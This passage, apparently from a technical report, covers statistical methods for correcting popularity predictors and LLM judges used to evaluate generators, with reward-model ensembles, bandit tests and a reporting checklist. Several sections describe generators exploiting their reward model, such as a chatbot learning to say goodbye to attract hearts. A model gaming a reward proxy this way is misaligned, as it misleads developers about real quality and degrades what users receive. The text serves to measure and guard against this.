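and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. With many scored items the first term almost vanishes. The precision then depends on the number of tested items and on how much the errors vary from item to item.

### A correction that reverses a ranking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publisher compares two headline generators. It scores 10,000 headlines from each and shows another 400 from each, chosen at random, to real readers. The figures are clicks per 1,000 impressions:

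| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, 10,000 scored headlines | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Average prediction, 400 tested headlines | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Real average, 400 tested headlines | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Average error (real minus predicted) | +0.8 | −4.0 |
| Corrected average | 30.8 | 29.0 |

By the predictions alone, B leads by 3.0 clicks. If the predictions for each generator have a standard deviation of 6.2, the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 3.2, so the result looks certain. After the correction, A leads by 1.8 clicks. With a standard deviation of 7.85 for the errors, each corrected average has a standard error of

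$$\sqrt{\frac{7.85^2}{400} + \frac{6.2^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.40$$

and the interval for A's lead runs from 0.7 to 2.9.

The publisher could also have ignored the predictor and compared the 400 real results for each generator. A would then lead by 1.9 clicks, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.3 if real click rates have a standard deviation of 10. Adding the predictions made the estimate somewhat more precise, but most of the precision came from the real tests. The correction doesn't depend on Prentice's conditions for a valid surrogate, because the publisher has real reactions to both generators.

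### What a correlation is worth

The predictor in this example has a correlation of 0.62 with real click rates among headlines from the same generator. It is also calibrated, meaning that headlines with one more predicted click get one more real click on average. The variance of its errors is then $1 - r^2$ times the variance of the real outcomes. With unlimited scored items, the number of real tests needed for a given precision therefore falls by a share $r^2$. For some correlations from earlier sections, this gives:

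| Correlation | Real tests saved, at most | Tests that replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (EngageNet on company tweets) | 38% | 616 |
| 0.45 (EngageNet without company and date) | 20% | 798 |
| 0.27 (GPT-5 on answers to the same prompt) | 7% | 927 |
| 0.07 (PickScore on company tweets) | 0.5% | 995 |

Even the best of these predictors would leave a developer with more than 60% of the real tests still to run.

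The saving can be smaller when two generators work from the same prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that it then depends on the correlation between the difference in two outputs' scores and the difference in their real outcomes. Two pictures for one tweet share a company and a date, so any part of EngageNet's 0.62 that comes from company or date doesn't help to compare them. Using the same prompts is still usually worthwhile. In six sets of machine translations, using different source texts for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average.

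Gao, Sicilia and Shi repeatedly sampled the same translations, each time drawing a small set with human ratings and a larger set without. For one language-model judge, 95% intervals computed from its scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals computed from human ratings alone.

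In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), a corrected model judge identified the best of three versions of an Amazon ranking system using 100 human labels, which took two hours of expert time. An A/B test confirmed the order, and daily sales rose by about 4%. On a public benchmark, adding a Claude model's judgments to 30 human labels cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. This is a 38% reduction in variance, which is what a correlation of 0.62 would give. In both studies people rated quality or relevance. A developer who wants to correct predicted clicks needs real clicks, because paid ratings would only correct the score towards raters' opinions.

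### Weak predictors and small samples

Many popularity predictors aren't calibrated. One trained on pairs gives scores with no fixed relation to clicks, so the developer can't subtract them from clicks directly. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying every prediction by a weight $\lambda$. The best weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

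which converts the score to the right scale and shrinks towards zero when the predictor is uninformative. Without a weight, a poor predictor does harm. If its predictions vary as much as real outcomes but correlate with them at only 0.07, the variance of the errors is 1.86 times that of the outcomes. The developer would then need 86% more real tests than with no predictor at all.

The developer has to estimate the weight from the tested items, and this has a cost. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that for normally distributed data the weighted estimate beats a plain average of the real outcomes only if

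$$|r| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

A predictor with a correlation of 0.62 passes this test with five tested items, but one with a correlation of 0.07 needs at least 207. With 100 tested items, the weaker predictor would increase the variance by about half a percent.

Small samples can also make the intervals too narrow, because the usual formula ignores the uncertainty in the weight. In one experiment by Mani and colleagues, with 20 tested items and a correlation of 0.81, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 87% of the time. They recommend splitting the tested items in half, estimating the weight on one half and the average on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that corrected results from judges that answer yes or no can become unstable when the tested sample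 is small.

### Which items to test, and when to test again

The correction requires the tested items to be a random sample of the items whose average popularity the developer wants to know. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 candidates, the winners' scores averaged 4.04 and their real popularity averaged 1.55, so a developer who tested only winners would measure an average error of −2.49. Applying that error to all candidates would make them look far less popular than they are, because their scores are right on average. Testing random candidates would show no average error and leave the winners' scores inflated. A developer who plans to publish winners therefore has to test a random sample of winners.

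Records of past use often fail this condition. AdLlama's advertisers chose which texts to run, so the clicks on those texts can't be used to correct the scores of everything AdLlama wrote. The predictor must also not have trained on the tested items, or its errors on them will be unusually small. The Engagement Arena's oracle had trained on all the real tweets in its dataset, so those tweets couldn't be used to correct its scores.

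Random sampling keeps the intervals valid even when the judge is very poor. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this by simulating people who check a random 5% to 15% of a model's judgments. In one test, the judges were all biased in the same direction. In another, the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and in a third, they all failed on the same 8% of items. The intervals remained valid in all three tests, even when the experimenter could look at the results repeatedly and stop at any point.

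A correction applies to only one version of a generator. Suppose the publisher trains generator A further on the predicted score, and its average prediction rises from 30 to 36 clicks. Adding the old error of +0.8 would give 36.8, but training favours headlines that the predictor overrates, so the average error has probably changed. If it is now −6, the real rate is 30 and training has not raised it. The chatbot trained on "Love" reactions changed in this way when it began to say goodbye more often. Measuring the new error requires a fresh sample of the new version's output.

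*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction that can tolerate some difference between the items used to test the judge and the items it scores. But the correction relies on an assumption about the judge, and a generator that learns to exploit the judge could easily make that assumption false.

### Safeguards during training

Real tests are too slow to run at every step of training, so developers also need a safeguard between tests. One option is a second judge that was not used to train the generator. It helps more when it shares fewer errors with the first. In the best-of-100 example, a second predictor with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 1.55, which is correct. If the two predictors shared half of their error variance, perhaps because both were trained on the same accounts, the second would give it 2.80, and half of the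 exaggeration would remain. A useful second judge therefore needs data from other accounts, periods or platforms. In Lee and colleagues' offline study at Meta, the second judge's scores fell from the second round of rewriting onwards.

An ensemble uses several predictors during training itself. The developer trains $K$ versions of the reward model and rewards a text $y$ with their average score minus a penalty for disagreement:

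$$R(y) = \bar{r}(y) - \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_k[\,r_k(y)\,]$$

If three models score one headline 5, 8 and 11, the average is 8 and the variance is 6, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the reward is 5. A headline with scores of 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4 ranks higher because its reward is just under 7.2. A stricter rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that this can be too cautious and hurt performance.

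The penalty seems to matter more than the averaging. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), a summary-writing generator rewarded with the ensemble's average score still over-optimised, as measured by a separate "gold" reward model. Adding the penalty stopped this, and the generator then scored lower on the ensemble but higher on the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that the advantage over a single reward model was clearer when training ran longer, and that the exact size of the penalty made little difference.

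Both experiments used a model as the final judge, so they don't show how well ensembles work with real clicks. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles also need more memory and computing power. A more basic weakness for popularity is that predictors trained on the same likes can make the same mistake. If every member of an ensemble has learned that goodbyes attract hearts, their scores won't vary and the penalty will be zero.

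Limits on how far the generator moves from its starting point, such as the KL penalty, require fewer resources, but the evidence for them is weaker. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping early, and AdLlama's texts became repetitive despite it. A limit slows the generator's drift, but the developer still needs an independent judge or real reactions to decide where to stop.

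Retraining the predictor on reactions to generated items addresses the cause of the problem, because the predictor can learn which generated texts it overrates. Ye and colleagues recommend retraining on recent data but did not test it. Alibaba's CTOP, which learned from live results for AI-written titles, was successful. This is indirect support for retraining, since its developers also changed the candidate titles. A small number of new results may not improve a predictor much. When Ye and colleagues increased the training data from 20% to 70% of Upworthy's headline tests, accuracy rose only from 44% to 46%. A few hundred results may therefore be more useful for measuring the predictor's bias than for retraining it. A developer who wants to do both would need to use separate results for each.

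### Letting predictions guide a live test

A developer can also use predictions as the starting point for a live test. Ye and colleagues built their system, LOLA, on a bandit algorithm, which shifts traffic towards better versions as clicks arrive. An ordinary bandit starts with no information, so it wastes impressions on weak headlines. LOLA treats each predicted click-through rate as if it came from 1,000 earlier impressions, so a prediction of 2% counts as 20 clicks. If the headline then gets 10 clicks in 1,000 real impressions, the combined estimate is 1.5%.

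For each headline, LOLA calculates an optimistic estimate of the rate,

$$U = \frac{c + 1000\,\hat{\mu}}{m + 1000} + 0.08\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{m + 1000}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the prediction, $c$ and $m$ are the headline's real clicks and impressions, and $t$ counts all impressions so far. The second term gives headlines with little data a chance. LOLA also calculates the estimate without the 1,000 imaginary impressions, keeps the lower of the two, and shows the headline for which this value is highest. Taking the lower value stops an overrated headline from holding on to traffic for long.

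Ye and colleagues simulated readers from the click-through rates recorded at Upworthy. LOLA's gain in clicks depended on how much traffic was available:

| Impressions per headline | Over a bandit without predictions | Over an A/B test followed by its winner | Over the predictor's choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

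With very little traffic, the predictor alone did as well as LOLA. As traffic grew, real clicks mattered more and the predictions mattered less.

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a live test at Naver Webtoon, a company that shows readers' comments to attract people to its comics. For four weeks, about 595,000 users per group saw comments chosen by one of three bandit algorithms. One started with no information, and the other two started from GPT-4.1's scores. Compared with the first, the version that adjusted the scores for male and female readers had a 1.5% higher click-through rate, which could be chance. The version that favoured comments expressing what was distinctive about a comic had a 5.7% lower rate.

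Both versions raised CTR on comments with 10 to 49 earlier impressions, by 9.5% and 7.8%. But the second version's scores had no clear relation to real clicks, and that version did worse than the plain bandit on comments with more than 200 impressions. The scores were also much too high. Lee, Kang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to give typical comments a click rate of 10% to 30%, while the real rate was about 1.8%. They counted each score as 40 impressions, so a comment that started at 20% would still have an estimated rate of about 5% after 200 real impressions. Comparing some scores with real clicks before the launch would have exposed both problems.

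*RHOPE* (Shi and Li, 2026) combines an adaptive test with prediction-powered estimates. In simulations and in data on cancer drugs, most of the benefit came from more precise estimates of each option. When the experimenter had to estimate the predictor's accuracy, there was a benefit only above a minimum correlation, as Mani and colleagues also found.

Adaptive tests complicate any later correction because they send more traffic to promising versions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to comparisons chosen based on earlier results, which most forms of the method don't allow. A simpler precaution is to reserve a small share of traffic for randomly chosen versions.

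### What a paper should report

A paper that uses a popularity predictor as a judge should report the following:

- The accounts, dates, platform and type of engagement in the predictor's training data, and any overlap with the generator's training. An overlap would expose circular evaluation.
- Pairwise accuracy on items from the same account, topic and period. A predictor that mainly recognises popular accounts or subjects will do badly here, even if its overall correlation is high.
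- Scores for blank or swapped content with the context unchanged. If they hardly differ from the normal scores, the predictor is judging the context.
- Each generator's scores by topic. These show whether a generator leads only because it chose more popular subjects.
- The number of candidates behind each published item. Without it, readers can't tell how much the winner's curse has inflated the score.
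- Real reactions to a random sample of each generator's final output, with the sample size, the corrected difference and its interval. A bias towards one generator's style would appear here.
- Predicted and real gains at two or more levels of optimisation pressure. Comparing them would reveal drift.
- Accuracy, variety and other qualities that the score leaves out, along with outputs from late in training. These can reveal harm that occurs while engagement is still rising.
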